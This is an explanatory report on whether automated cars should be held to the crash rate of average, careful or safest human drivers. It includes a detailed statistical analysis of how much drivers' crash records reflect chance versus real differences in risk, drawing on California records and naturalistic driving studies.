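# Should automated cars be safer than the safest human drivers, or only safer than the average?

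## What the question asks

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of a car's driving, without human supervision, in stated conditions such as certain roads and weather. The American company Waymo already uses one to carry taxi passengers. Developers and governments mostly say that these systems should be safer than a human driver. But people differ widely in how often they crash, and each person's risk changes from day to day with sleep, alcohol and phone use. A system that crashed as often as the average driver would be safer than some drivers and more dangerous than others. If a few drivers account for much of the risk, it would be more dangerous than most.

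### Crash rates and two kinds of average

Transport has no standard definition of safety, as *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology in 2020. Researchers have traditionally relied on crash rates, which are the number of crashes divided by the amount of driving, usually per million miles. Exposure, the amount and kind of driving during which a crash could have happened, matters as much as the number of crashes, because someone with no crashes in ten years may be a careful driver or may hardly drive.

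Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, warns that measuring exposure in miles favors driving on empty freeways, where a car covers distance quickly at little risk. Hours have the opposite weakness, since a car idling in a parking lot adds hours at almost no risk, and Goodall recommends using both measures. Counting the miles traveled by each person on board is worse for this purpose, because a company could improve its rate just by carrying more riders.

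A driver's underlying risk is the crash rate that driver would show over an unlimited period. Nobody can observe it directly, so the figures here are invented. Ten people each drive 10,000 miles a year, with underlying risks of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 24 crashes per million miles. The mean is 5, and the median, the level with half the group on either side, is 3. Nine of the ten drivers are safer than the mean because the one risky driver raises it from 2.9 to 5. Real risk is also skewed in this direction.

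In this report, "the average driver" refers to the mean, not the median. The distinction matters when people say they drive better than average. Nine drivers in a group of ten can be better than the mean if the tenth is much worse, but no more than half can be better than the median.

The mean also depends on how it is calculated. If the risky driver drove only half as far as the others, the mean of the ten individual rates would still be 5, but dividing all crashes by all driving would give 4. National crash rates per mile are calculated the second way, so they give more weight to people who drive a lot.

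Crash records over short periods are a poor guide to underlying risk. The risky driver covers 50,000 miles in five years and can expect 1.2 crashes. If crashes happen at random, that driver still has about a 30% chance of having none, and each driver with a rate of 3 crashes per million miles has about a 14% chance of having at least one. Ranking drivers by their five-year records could therefore place the most dangerous driver in the group equal with the safest.

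Crooked Timber's *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots (now with link)* (2018) assumed that 20% of drivers cause 80% of crashes. It applied the same rule to the remaining drivers and concluded that 4% of drivers cause 96% of crashes, so the other 96% might drive as well as automated cars or better. This arithmetic is wrong. Applying the rule to the remaining drivers gives 36% causing 96% of crashes, while applying it within the worst fifth gives 4% causing 64%. The post's underlying concern does not depend on these numbers, because a minority of dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate above that of most drivers.

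### Four candidate bars

The average driver is the usual starting point. In the RAND commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), the researcher Nidhi Kalra calls it sensible to allow automated cars once they are safer than the average human driver, but notes that makers might then have little reason to make them safer than required. A similar standard, positive risk balance, requires automated driving to cause less harm in total than the human driving it is compared with. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a German ethics commission, which in 2017 made such a reduction in harm a condition of licensing.

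The objection to using the average is that national crash figures include drunk and distracted driving, so a car that matches them is, in Goodall's words, "somewhere between drunk and sober."

**The model driver, or the competent and careful driver.** Goodall defines the model driver as sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Most drivers are in this state only some of the time. Suppose one of the drivers with an overall crash rate of 3 is distracted for a tenth of all miles, and has a rate of 12 when distracted and 2 when attentive. An automated car with a rate of 2.5 would be safer than this driver over a year, but less safe than the same driver when attentive.

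Several laws and regulations already use a legal standard similar to the model driver, called the competent and careful driver. It describes how someone drives and does not specify a crash rate. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats it as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who can drive well but are not always careful. Passing a driving test would not be enough to show that a car meets this standard. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo considered using a driving test and judged it too low a standard, partly because people keep learning after they get a license.

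Some possible standards fall between the average driver and the safest. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which jointly reviewed the law on automated vehicles and reported in 2022, consulted on the standard of a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault. They also suggested comparing automated cars with human driving after excluding the harm caused by unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or drunk drivers. That would exclude much of the worst driving but still include tired and inattentive drivers.

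**A high rank among drivers.** Under this standard, the system must match, for example, the 10% or 1% of drivers with the lowest underlying risk. Matching the median driver is the mildest version. A rank is more intuitive than a rate per million miles, but somebody has to convert it into a rate before anyone can test a car against it. Goodall warns that if the conversion uses crash records, a car held to the 99th percentile might have to be perfect, because many drivers never crash. Using underlying risk instead avoids this problem. The safest of the ten invented drivers will almost certainly have no crashes in five years, but still has an underlying risk of 1 per million miles, which a car could meet or beat.

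**A fixed multiple.** The last approach requires a margin over one of the other bars. People who responded to the Law Commissions suggested anything from a 5% improvement on human drivers to a 75% one, and Goodall found commentators asking for factors from 2 to 100. A 75% reduction means one quarter of the crashes, or "four times safer", and a factor of 100 means a 99% reduction. The choice of bar matters as much as the size of the multiple, because being twice as safe as the average driver may be a weaker requirement than matching a very safe one.

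The table applies several of these bars to the ten invented drivers. Without automated cars, the group would have 50 crashes if each person drove a million miles.

| Bar the car just meets | Crashes per million miles | Drivers safer than the car | Crashes if all ten switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 5 | 9 | 50 |
| 20% better than average | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Median driver | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Safest tenth | 1 | 0 | 10 |
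| Ten times better than average | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

The table has no row for the model driver because people's overall crash rates do not show how they drive when sober and attentive.

The choice of standard can change how a crash is judged. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes two responses. Waymo's defenders argued that a human driver would have braked later and hit the child harder, which makes the event a success by the standard of ordinary driving. The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks instead whether a careful driver would already have slowed down, given the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children in plain view. If so, the car was going too fast before the child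 ran out, even though it braked quickly.

### Three questions that people often merge

Much of the disagreement about these bars comes from people answering different questions.

One question is how safe a government should require a system to be before permitting it on public roads. It concerns everyone, including pedestrians and other drivers who never chose to share the road with the system. A car that crashes 4 times per million miles looks good by this measure, since it would cut the invented group's crashes by a fifth if everyone switched. But the total depends on who switches. If the car only matched the average of 5 and only the risky driver switched, crashes would fall from 50 to 31. If the nine others switched and the risky driver kept driving, crashes would rise to 69.

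Total deaths can also fall while danger shifts from one group to another. Goodall gives the example of a system that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance and may still be unacceptable. The Law Commissions concluded that how much risk to accept is a political judgment that ministers should make.

Another question is how safe an automated car must be for a particular person to reduce their risk by switching to it. It must be safer than that person's own driving, on the roads and at the times they would otherwise drive. The car with a risk of 4 would be much safer for the driver with a risk of 24, but less safe for the drivers at 1, 2 and 3. It might still be the right choice for one of them after a sleepless night. For someone who would otherwise take a taxi, the comparison is with the taxi driver. These comparisons don't determine whether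 a government should allow the car, because a permit does not oblige anyone to use it.

The remaining question is the factual one of what the public will accept. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects people to judge each crash by whether they believe they would have avoided it themselves, and to give the technology little credit for the crashes it prevents. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, agrees in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people compare machines with an idealized version of themselves. He sees this as a double standard that leads to more deaths by slowing adoption. Koopman instead thinks companies should stop relying entirely on the claim that their cars are safer than human drivers, and should earn trust through openness and accountability.

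Public acceptance is relevant to whether automated cars should be allowed. The Law Commissions start from the usual definition of "safe", which is that something is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. But a safety standard that satisfies the public could be higher than the one that would save the most lives, and a system the public accepts could be a bad choice for a very safe driver.

### Which crashes, and compared with what

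All of these bars require a human benchmark, which is the human crash rate to which an automated system's rate is compared. A fair benchmark covers the same places, types of road and types of crash as the system's rate. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new automated car, with modern safety equipment, on empty city streets in fair weather, to the average human driver in a 12-year-old car, whose miles include snow, twilight and dangerous secondary roads. The new car could have a lower crash rate without driving any better. In another of their examples, the automated car is safer only because it has automatic emergency braking, and it would be safer still with a person driving it.

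The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash, which could be any contact, a crash reported to the police, one that injures somebody, or one that kills. Suppose an automated car has 60 contacts over the distance in which the ten drivers have 50, mostly because other cars bump into it from behind at low speed, but it injures people half as often. It fails the average-driver bar on contacts and passes it on injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes earlier research in which the gap between one driverless fleet and human drivers varied with the type of crash, even though the miles were the same.

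Using different categories of crash for automated cars and human drivers is worse than using any single category for both. Many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, so comparing all automated-car crashes, however minor, with only police-reported human crashes makes automated cars look less safe than they are.

Deaths matter most but take the longest to measure. American driving causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so according to RAND's commentary, a system would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as people. Less severe crashes are far more common and can be measured much sooner, but it is less certain whether they predict deaths. Koopman and Widen point out that a fleet shares its software, so one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that a long record of minor ones gave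 no reason to expect.

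## What drivers' accident records show, and how much of it is chance

The case against using the average driver as a bar depends on how much a minority of risky drivers raises the average crash rate. Crash records always show a few people with several crashes and a large majority with none. Much of that pattern is luck, and statisticians can estimate how much. A lot of the evidence comes from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles has studied samples of its driver files since the 1950s.

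### Three years of California records

Coppin, McBride and Peck (1967), in *The 1964 California Driver Record Study*, tried to predict crashes from the records and biographical details of a random sample of about 2% of the state's licensed drivers. Weber, in *A Stochastic Approach to Automobile Compensation*, analyzed 148,006 drivers from this sample whose records covered 1961 to 1963. Some reports for late 1963 had not reached the files, so the records effectively cover about 2.9 years.

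These records count every reported crash a driver was involved in, regardless of fault, so a collision between two cars appears on both drivers' records. They leave out unreported crashes. They also don't include mileage, so underlying risk here has to mean crashes per driver per year.

| Crashes on record | Drivers | Expected if all drivers had equal risk | Expected from the gamma model |
|---|---|---|---|
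| 0 | 122,593 | 120,645 | 122,638 |
| 1 | 21,350 | 24,660 | 21,257 |
| 2 | 3,425 | 2,520 | 3,457 |
| 3 | 530 | 172 | 550 |
| 4 | 89 | 9 | 86 |
| 5 or more | 19 | fewer than 1 | 18 |

Fewer than 3% of these drivers had two or more crashes, but they had 29% of all the crashes. Much of this concentration could come from chance rather than from a dangerous minority. The equal-risk column shows that if every driver had the same risk, 1.8% would still have two or more crashes, and they would have 18% of the total.

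Luck doesn't fully explain the differences between drivers' records, though. If every driver had the same risk, about 181 drivers in the sample would have had three or more crashes, but 638 did. There were also about 1,900 more drivers with no crashes than equal risk would produce. We would expect both excesses if some drivers are riskier than others.

### Separating chance from real differences

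The standard way to separate chance from real differences in accident risk comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In one group of women making 6-inch shells, 26 had three or more accidents in about five weeks, when about 8 would be expected by chance alone, according to figures reproduced in Haight (2001), *Accident Proneness*. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, described the accident counts that chance alone would produce and how real counts might differ from them. Their three-step model works for drivers as well as factory workers.

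**One driver.** Divide a period into intervals so short that nobody could crash twice in one of them. Suppose a driver has the same tiny chance of crashing in every interval, whatever happened before. The number of crashes then follows a Poisson distribution. For a driver with an underlying risk of λ crashes a year, the probability of exactly n crashes in T years is

P(n) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^n / n!

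The mean number of crashes is λT, and so is the variance, which measures how widely the counts scatter around the mean. If all drivers in a population had the same risk, the variance of their crash counts would equal the mean, so any variance above the mean suggests that their risks differ.

**Many drivers.** Now let λ vary from person to person. The model assumes that it follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that allows only positive values and has a long tail of high ones:

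f(λ) = (k/m)^k × λ^(k−1) × e^(−kλ/m) / Γ(k)

Here m is the mean risk, Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions, and k is the shape parameter. The variance of underlying risk is m²/k, so drivers differ a lot when k is small and are nearly identical when k is very large. When k is 1, the curve is highest at zero risk and falls steadily from there.

**The counts.** Combining the two distributions gives the negative binomial distribution. A driver picked at random has exactly n crashes in T years with probability

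P(n) = [Γ(k+n) / (n! Γ(k))] × [k/(k+mT)]^k × [mT/(k+mT)]^n

For the California sample, Weber estimated a mean of 0.0711 crashes per driver per year and a k of 1.14. The last column of the table shows the number of drivers predicted from these estimates. In the rows for three or more crashes, where the equal-risk figures had the largest percentage errors, the predictions are within about 20 drivers of the real count.

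The variance of the counts has two parts:

variance = mT + (mT)²/k

The term mT is the variance that chance would cause even if all drivers were identical, and (mT)²/k is the variance that comes from real differences between drivers. Over the California period, mT is 0.204 and (mT)²/k is 0.037, so chance accounts for about 85% of the variance in drivers' records and real differences for only about 15%.

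Drivers differ widely in underlying risk, even though chance accounts for 85% of the variance in their three-year crash records. The same estimates put the standard deviation of that risk at 94% of the mean. Little of this spread shows up in three years of records because the average driver has only one reported crash every 14 years. If each driver's risk stayed the same, real differences would account for about 6% of the variance after one year and half of it after 16 years.

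An older sample gives a similar result. Harwayne's *Merit Rating in Private Passenger Automobile Liability Insurance* found that the variance in accident counts among 94,935 California drivers over the three years ending in 1958 was 1.18 times the mean, so real differences between drivers account for about 15% of the variance. Harwayne also noted that some license holders might not drive at all, which would make drivers look more unequal than they are. If 10% of the sample were non-drivers, removing them would raise k from about 0.9 to 1.1.

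The estimate of k is less certain than the close fit suggests. Weber got values between 0.85 and 1.07 for single years and took the variation as a sign that drivers' risk shifts over time. There is also no strong reason to expect underlying risk to follow a gamma distribution exactly. The distribution is used mainly because it makes the mathematics easy. Three-year records are especially uninformative about the safest drivers, because a very safe driver and a fairly safe one will usually both have zero crashes. This makes it hard to use these records to set a standard based on the safest tenth or hundredth of drivers.

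Underlying risk depends on how much and where people drive, as well as on their skill. Over the study period, drivers living in Los Angeles and San Francisco averaged 0.241 reported crashes each, compared with 0.147 for those in the least crash-prone group of counties. Weber divided the sample into groups by sex, marital status, residence, age, traffic convictions and earlier crashes, then tested whether chance could explain the remaining differences within each group. It could in 167 of the 193 groups large enough to test. If everyone in a group had equal risk, about 183 groups should have passed, so some differences in risk probably remained, and many groups were too small for the test to detect them.

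### Why a few drivers seem to have most of the crashes

People have long used crash records to argue that a small group of bad drivers causes most crashes. In *Interpreting Accident Statistics*, Ferreira (1971) examined a typical example, a survey in which the 6% of families with several accidents had at least 45% of all accidents. This seems to imply that taking those people off the road would nearly halve the number of crashes.

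The share of drivers who have all the crashes depends on how long the survey lasts. In any week, it is less than 1%. Haight quotes a similar example from Britain in 1952, when about 6 million people had licenses and some 200,000 vehicles were involved in injury accidents. At most about 3% of drivers had all the injury accidents that year, and about 0.0004% had all those in an average hour. These small percentages don't show that the other drivers were incapable of crashing.

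Ferreira compared such figures with what chance would produce over the same period. He obtained six years of records for each of 7,842 randomly chosen California drivers from a research institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. Six years was unusual because most states deleted records after three. The drivers had 3,877 crashes, or 0.0822 per driver per year.

Crashes in these records were also concentrated among a minority of drivers, but Ferreira calculated that much of this concentration would remain if all the drivers had equal risk. About 20% of the drivers had all the crashes in the first three years, and 4% had a quarter of those in the full six. Over five years, for instance, 20% of the drivers had three quarters of the crashes, and with equal risk about 23.5% of the drivers would have had them.

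The same calculation applies to the survey figure. If every driver had the California average risk, about 6% of them would still have 45% of the crashes in any two-year period. The comparison is inexact because the survey figure is for families, which may have several drivers, but it shows that the statistic could arise without any bad drivers.

Six years of records still clearly did not fit the assumption that all drivers have equal risk. That assumption predicted that 96 drivers would have three crashes and 12 would have four, but the actual numbers were 167 and 54. The gamma model predicted 173 and 50, with a k of 1.40. When Ferreira fitted the model to parts of the six years, k ranged from 1.1 to 1.6, a range he thought too small to change the distribution's shape much.

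Ferreira used the fitted model to estimate how crashes would be distributed among drivers in the long run, after luck had evened out. About 7% of drivers had an underlying risk of at least one crash every five years, and they would account for 22% of all crashes. Only 0.06% had a risk above one crash every two years, and they would account for 0.38%. Ferreira thought that one crash every five years hardly matched the popular image of a chronic repeater. He concluded that the data gave no reason to believe that chronic repeaters account for more than 1% or 2% of reported crashes.

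In the gamma model, the riskiest 20% of drivers have about 47% of crashes in the long run with Ferreira's estimates and about 50% with Weber's. The Crooked Timber post described earlier used a much higher figure, the rule that 20% of drivers cause 80% of crashes.

Ferreira counted every reported crash equally, but severe crashes could be concentrated among fewer drivers than minor ones. He acknowledged that alcoholics, an estimated 6% of drivers, were involved in about a quarter of fatal crashes. Still, that 6% was 6 million people, and they were involved in about 12,000 fatal crashes a year. Very few of them could have been in a fatal crash in any one year, so a high-risk group need not consist of the same people crashing repeatedly.

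### The dispute over accident proneness

Greenwood and Yule's idea that people differ in their susceptibility to accidents soon became popularly known as "accident proneness", and psychologists tried to measure it. Haight describes an early British study that tested people's reaction time, coordination and similar abilities, and found only weak links with their accident records. Hundreds of papers followed over about thirty years, but none produced a test that could predict who would have accidents.

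The idea spread anyway. In 1938 a report to the US Congress described a small group of drivers who were "definitely accident prone" and a much larger group who were "just as definitely accident free". It claimed that one half of a driver's history could predict the other half. Haight suggests this appealed to officials because it meant they could prevent crashes cheaply by taking away a few licenses.

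Researchers began to challenge this view in the 1940s. H. M. Johnson reviewed more than two hundred studies in 1946 and found nearly all their statistical analyses faulty. In 1952 A. M. Adelstein published a study of South African railway shunters, who did dangerous work under fairly similar conditions. Chance was enough to explain the differences in their injury counts over the first five years. Evidence of real differences was stronger among the 122 men he could follow for eleven years, but he judged these differences to have little practical importance. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not have significantly more than the others over the next three years.

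Greenwood and Yule recognized that an excess of repeat accidents could arise either because people differed in risk from the start or because an accident changed a person's chance of having another. A crash might, for example, make a driver nervous and therefore more likely to crash again. In 1941 J. O. Irwin proved that this second process can produce the same negative binomial distribution as the first, so a good fit to the accident counts can't show which explanation is right.

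Ferreira used the dates of crashes to test whether drivers have lasting differences in risk or whether a crash changes a driver's later risk. Among drivers with two crashes in six years, the crashes were spread across the years as they would be if each person's risk were constant. A model in which each crash changed the risk of the next fit the records less well. Both results favor lasting differences between drivers, at least over six years.

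Drivers have lasting differences in risk, though these don't divide them into the prone and the safe. In the California sample, three and a half times as many drivers had three or more crashes as chance would produce. Haight argued in 2001 that the original factory figures were close enough to a Poisson distribution to suggest that the accidents were random, but that sample was much smaller, and his conclusion goes too far as a general view of crashes. He thought that accident proneness probably does exist but can't be measured, perhaps because clumsy people learn to compensate.

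### What a record predicts

The model can also estimate a person's risk from their record. Take the gamma distribution as the mix of risks among all drivers. Someone with a risk of λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of going T years without a crash. Multiplying the two, and leaving out constants, gives the mix of risks among drivers whose records are still clean:

λ^(k−1) × e^(−kλ/m) × e^(−λT) = λ^(k−1) × e^(−(k/m + T)λ)

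This is another gamma distribution with the same k, and its mean is

expected risk after T clean years = m·k / (k + mT)

A driver with n crashes in T years has an expected crash rate of m(k+n)/(k+mT) per year, where m is the average rate for all drivers and k is larger when drivers differ less in risk. Each additional crash therefore raises the estimate by the same amount. California's records fit this pattern reasonably well. Gebers and Peck (1987) found that crash risk there rises "fairly linearly" with the number of past crashes.

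The table shows the formula's results for drivers with clean records, using Ferreira's values of 0.0822 for m and 1.40 for k and assuming that each driver's underlying risk stays the same.

| Years without a reported crash | Drivers who get that far | Their expected risk, compared with the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 6% lower |
| 3 | 80% | 15% lower |
| 6 | 66% | 26% lower |
| 10 | 52% | 37% lower |
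| 20 | 34% | 54% lower |
| 50 | 15% | 75% lower |

Six years without a crash is therefore weak evidence of safe driving. Two thirds of drivers have such a record, and as a group they are only about a quarter safer than average. Fifty years without a crash would be much stronger evidence, but drivers with that record would still have an expected 0.021 crashes a year each, or about one every 48 years. Many people who have never crashed are safe drivers who have also been lucky.

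The drivers in each row still differ a good deal in risk. Because k stays the same, risk varies as much among drivers with clean records, relative to their own average, as it does among all drivers. Drivers with clean records are more likely to be low-risk, but a clean record does not identify the safest drivers.

Insurers gave discounts for clean records long before anyone applied this model to them. Harwayne cites an English scheme that took 10% off the premium after one year without a claim, 15% after two and 20% after three. For the same periods, the formula gives reductions in risk of 6%, 11% and 15%. The two sets of numbers are of similar size, though they are not strictly comparable because the discounts applied to the full premium and depended on claims.

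Weber's data allow a direct test, because they show how often people with different records in 1961 and 1962 crashed in 1963. The rates below are crashes per driver in the roughly 10½ months of 1963 that the files covered. The predictions come from the formula, with k set to the average of Weber's three single-year estimates. They treat everyone with two or more crashes as having had exactly two.

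| Crashes in 1961–62 | Men, actual | Men, predicted | Women, actual | Women, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.127 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| 2 or more | 0.145 | 0.186 | 0.101 | 0.107 |

Men with two or more crashes in the first two years crashed about twice as often in 1963 as men with none. That difference is useful to an insurer with thousands of customers, but it is a poor way to predict whether one person will crash, because at least 85% of the men with the worst records had no reported crash in 1963.

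The model's predictions are close for women, but for men, past crashes mattered less than it predicted. One likely reason is that the model assumes each driver's risk is constant, but a man who drove a lot or drank heavily in 1961 may have stopped by 1963. A bad record partly reflects a bad period, so the driver's later record tends to be closer to the average than the model predicts.

### Later records

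The same broad pattern appears in California records from the 1980s and 1990s. Gebers (2003), in *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors*, used a 1% sample of the state's drivers. About 86% of them had no reported crash from 1996 to 1998, 12% had one, and 1.6% had two or more. They averaged about 0.05 reported crashes per driver per year, fewer than in the 1960s. Some of this decline may come from changes in reporting, since the state had raised the amount of damage above which a crash had to be reported.

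Gebers compared drivers' crashes in 1993–95 with their crashes in 1996–98. Drivers with three or more crashes in the first period averaged 3.3 times as many in the second as drivers with none, although two thirds of the drivers with three or more had no crash in the second. The 87% of drivers with no crashes in the first period had 80% of the crashes in the second. The 1.6% with two or more had only about 3%, so taking all of them off the road would have prevented few of the later crashes.

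The correlation between a driver's crash counts in the two three-year periods was 0.074, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.131 when Gebers compared two six-year periods. Chance affects crash counts so much that even large, permanent differences in risk between drivers would produce a weak correlation, so these low figures don't prove that drivers hardly differ. If k is 1.5, which is about what the counts from the 1990s imply, and each driver's risk never changes, the model predicts correlations of about 0.09 for the three-year periods and 0.17 for the six-year ones. The real correlations are roughly four fifths of those predictions, which again suggests that people's risk lasts for years but also shifts.

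Gebers found that the correlation between past and later crashes was weaker when counting only crashes for which the driver was responsible, at 0.051 instead of 0.074. Counting only those crashes removes some bad luck, but they were much rarer on the records, so leaving out the others also discarded useful information. Traffic citations, which are more common than crashes, predicted later crashes slightly better than past crashes did, with a correlation of 0.096.

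Adding more information about drivers improves crash prediction only a little. Gebers (1999), in *Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk*, tested 17 statistical models on about 140,000 drivers, using various combinations of age, sex, license type, citations and past crashes. The best model identified 27.6% of the drivers who crashed in the next four years, compared with about 17% if the same number of drivers had been picked at random. The model was better at ranking groups. The thousand drivers with the highest predicted risk had 603 crashes over those four years, about three times the average.

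In the later records, drivers with no reported crash from 1990 to 1995 averaged about 13% fewer crashes per driver per year in 1996–98 than the whole sample, half the 26% reduction that Ferreira's estimates give for six clean years. Most of the gap arises because reported crashes were less common in the later records, and six years without one is weaker evidence of safe driving when they are rarer. With the 1990s average and a k of 1.5, the formula predicts a 17% reduction.

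The remaining difference, between 17% and 13%, would be expected if some drivers' risk changed after their clean years. Such changes would matter far more over fifty years, and the estimate that a driver with a clean record that long is 75% safer than average depends on assuming that risk stays constant. The same formula gives 63% with the 1990s figures, again assuming no change in how the person drives.

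## Risk per mile from recorded driving

California's driver files don't include mileage, so someone who hardly drives can look like a very safe driver. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes*, give the example of one driver who travels 5,000 miles a year and has 10 crashes and near-crashes, and another who travels 20,000 miles and has 30. The first has 2,000 events per million miles and the second has 1,500, so the driver with three times as many events may be the safer one.

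The missing mileage also makes the California estimates of k hard to interpret. Some people have more crashes per year only because they drive more, which makes the differences in risk between drivers look larger than they are per mile. But if people who drive little crash more often per mile, the yearly figures hide some of those differences.

### How researchers record everyday driving

A naturalistic driving study puts cameras and sensors in people's own cars and records their everyday trips for months. For the 100-Car Study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute equipped the cars of about 100 commuters around Washington, DC, and recorded their driving for roughly a year. Each car had five camera views, accelerometers, a GPS receiver and radar hidden behind the license plates.

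Software searched the recordings for signs of trouble, such as braking at 0.6 g or more (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). Trained staff then watched more than 110,000 of these moments to decide which were real events. They counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, including hitting a curb at over 35 mph. A near-crash was when somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. They found 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes.

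The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) repeated this on a much larger scale, with more than 3,500 drivers at six sites across the United States. They drove over 30 million miles and had about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports about 58 crashes per million miles for 2,790 of these drivers. Only about 10 of the 58 were serious enough to be police-reportable, so most of these crashes would never appear in records like California's.

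### Risk groups in the 100-Car Study

Klauer and colleagues calculated how often each of 101 drivers in the 100-Car Study had a crash or near-crash for which the driver was at least partly at fault. The mean rate was 552 events per million miles, and 72 of the drivers were below it. At the extremes, 39 "safe" drivers averaged 63 events per million miles and 15 "unsafe" drivers averaged 2,113.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between the groups, because the researchers sorted drivers by the same events that they then averaged. Even if every driver had the same underlying risk, chance would put some in the safe group and others in the unsafe group. A fair test would sort drivers by their events in one period and count their events in another.

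But luck can't explain most of the spread here. At the mean rate, a driver who covered the study's median distance of about 12,000 miles would expect between six and seven events. Chance alone would then give drivers' rates a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean, but the group figures imply a standard deviation of about 140%. Subtracting the part due to chance leaves a k of roughly 0.5, which means more inequality than in California's crash records. That estimate depends heavily on a few drivers with very high rates, and chance affects the rates of those who drove little more strongly. The researchers had also deliberately recruited additional young drivers and high-mileage drivers.

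*Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) states that 6% of drivers account for 65% of crashes and near-crashes, citing Guo and Fang's 2013 analysis of the 100-Car data. That analysis divided drivers into three groups by their rates of these events. The high-risk 6% averaged 3.95 events per 1,000 miles, the next 12% averaged 1.75, and the low-risk 84% averaged 0.39.

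These averages don't support the 65% figure. If everyone had driven equally far, the high-risk group would have had about 31% of the events. To reach 65%, its members would have had to drive about four times as far as the others. (The three percentages add up to 102%, but correcting that would change the result only slightly.)

The analysis also grouped drivers by the same events it then counted. It used k-means clustering, which assigns each driver to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The method produces as many groups as the analyst asks for, so getting three groups does not show that there are three kinds of driver.

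### Truck drivers and teenagers

*Identifying High-Risk Commercial Truck Drivers Using a Naturalistic Approach* (Soccolich, Hickman and Hanowski, 2011) combined two naturalistic studies of truck drivers and divided 200 of the drivers into three groups with another clustering method.

| Group | Drivers | Share of miles | Share of events | Events per 1,000 miles | Miles per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
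| Safe | 119 | 75.9% | 24.8% | 0.5 | 17,100 |
| Average | 50 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 2.4 | 9,100 |
| Risky | 31 | 7.1% | 50.3% | 11.7 | 6,100 |

"Safety-critical events" are a much broader category than crashes. They include milder conflicts and unintentional lane departures with no hazard nearby, such as drifting onto an empty shoulder.

The researchers again sorted drivers by the events they counted, but the risky drivers had far too many events for luck to be the main explanation. They averaged 72 each, while drivers covering the same distance at the overall rate would have averaged about 10. Differences in working conditions are a more serious concern, because Soccolich and colleagues did not check whether the groups drove similar routes. The risky drivers also had more events per mile that were not their fault, which more dangerous routes could explain.

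The two original studies may also have differed in how many events they detected. One recorded about 22,000 miles per driver and the other about 7,000. The risky drivers' low mileage suggests that many of them came from the second study. If its staff detected more events per mile, its drivers would seem riskier than those in the first study even if both groups drove the same way.

An earlier study of 42 local truck drivers, which Soccolich and colleagues cite as support, better illustrates how luck can concentrate incidents among a few drivers. Six drivers had 29 of the 77 incidents for which truck drivers were responsible, or 38%, in 12% of the driving hours. But the 42 drivers averaged fewer than two incidents each, and if they had all had the same risk and driven the same hours, the six with the most incidents would still have had about 25.

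Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2014), in *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers*, followed 42 teenagers through their first 18 months of independent driving. K-means clustering sorted them into three groups, which averaged 21.8, 8.3 and 2.1 crashes and near-crashes per 10,000 km (about 3.5, 1.3 and 0.3 per 1,000 miles). Rates in the high-risk and low-risk groups did not change significantly during the study, which suggests that the differences between these two groups last.

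If the groups were based on the whole 18 months, though, some of this stability comes from the grouping itself, because a teenager with a high total must have had high rates for much of the period. Sorting the teenagers by their first six months and comparing them over the next twelve would avoid the problem. In slides about the study, Guo (2014) acknowledged that the three groups were predefined and proposed treating each driver separately.

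### Differences among SHRP 2 drivers

Engström and colleagues started with 2,458 SHRP 2 drivers and compared rates of crashes and near-crashes per mile for 1,809 of them across two consecutive three-month periods. In the first period, 25.4% of drivers accounted for 80% of the sum of all drivers' rates, which the researchers likened to the 80–20 rule.

Most of that concentration could be luck. SHRP 2 drivers averaged only about half an event each in three months. Even if they had all had the same risk and driven the same distance, the unluckiest 25.4% would have had about 70% of the events.

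Of the drivers who were high-risk in the first three months, 40% were also high-risk in the second period, compared with 18% of the other drivers. If risk in the first period had been unrelated to risk in the second, both figures would have been about 24%. Differences in risk between drivers therefore persist to some extent, but most of the high-risk group left it within three months.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how unequal drivers are per mile. Suppose each driver's crash rate follows the gamma model and is unrelated to how far the person drives. Then

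variance of crash counts = μ + μ² × [(1 + 1/k)(1 + c²) − 1]

where μ is the mean number of crashes per driver and c is the standard deviation of mileage divided by its mean. The 2,790 drivers averaged 0.605 crashes, with a variance of 1.32, and c was 0.70. Solving the equation gives a k of about 1.0. The same calculation for other events gives the values below.

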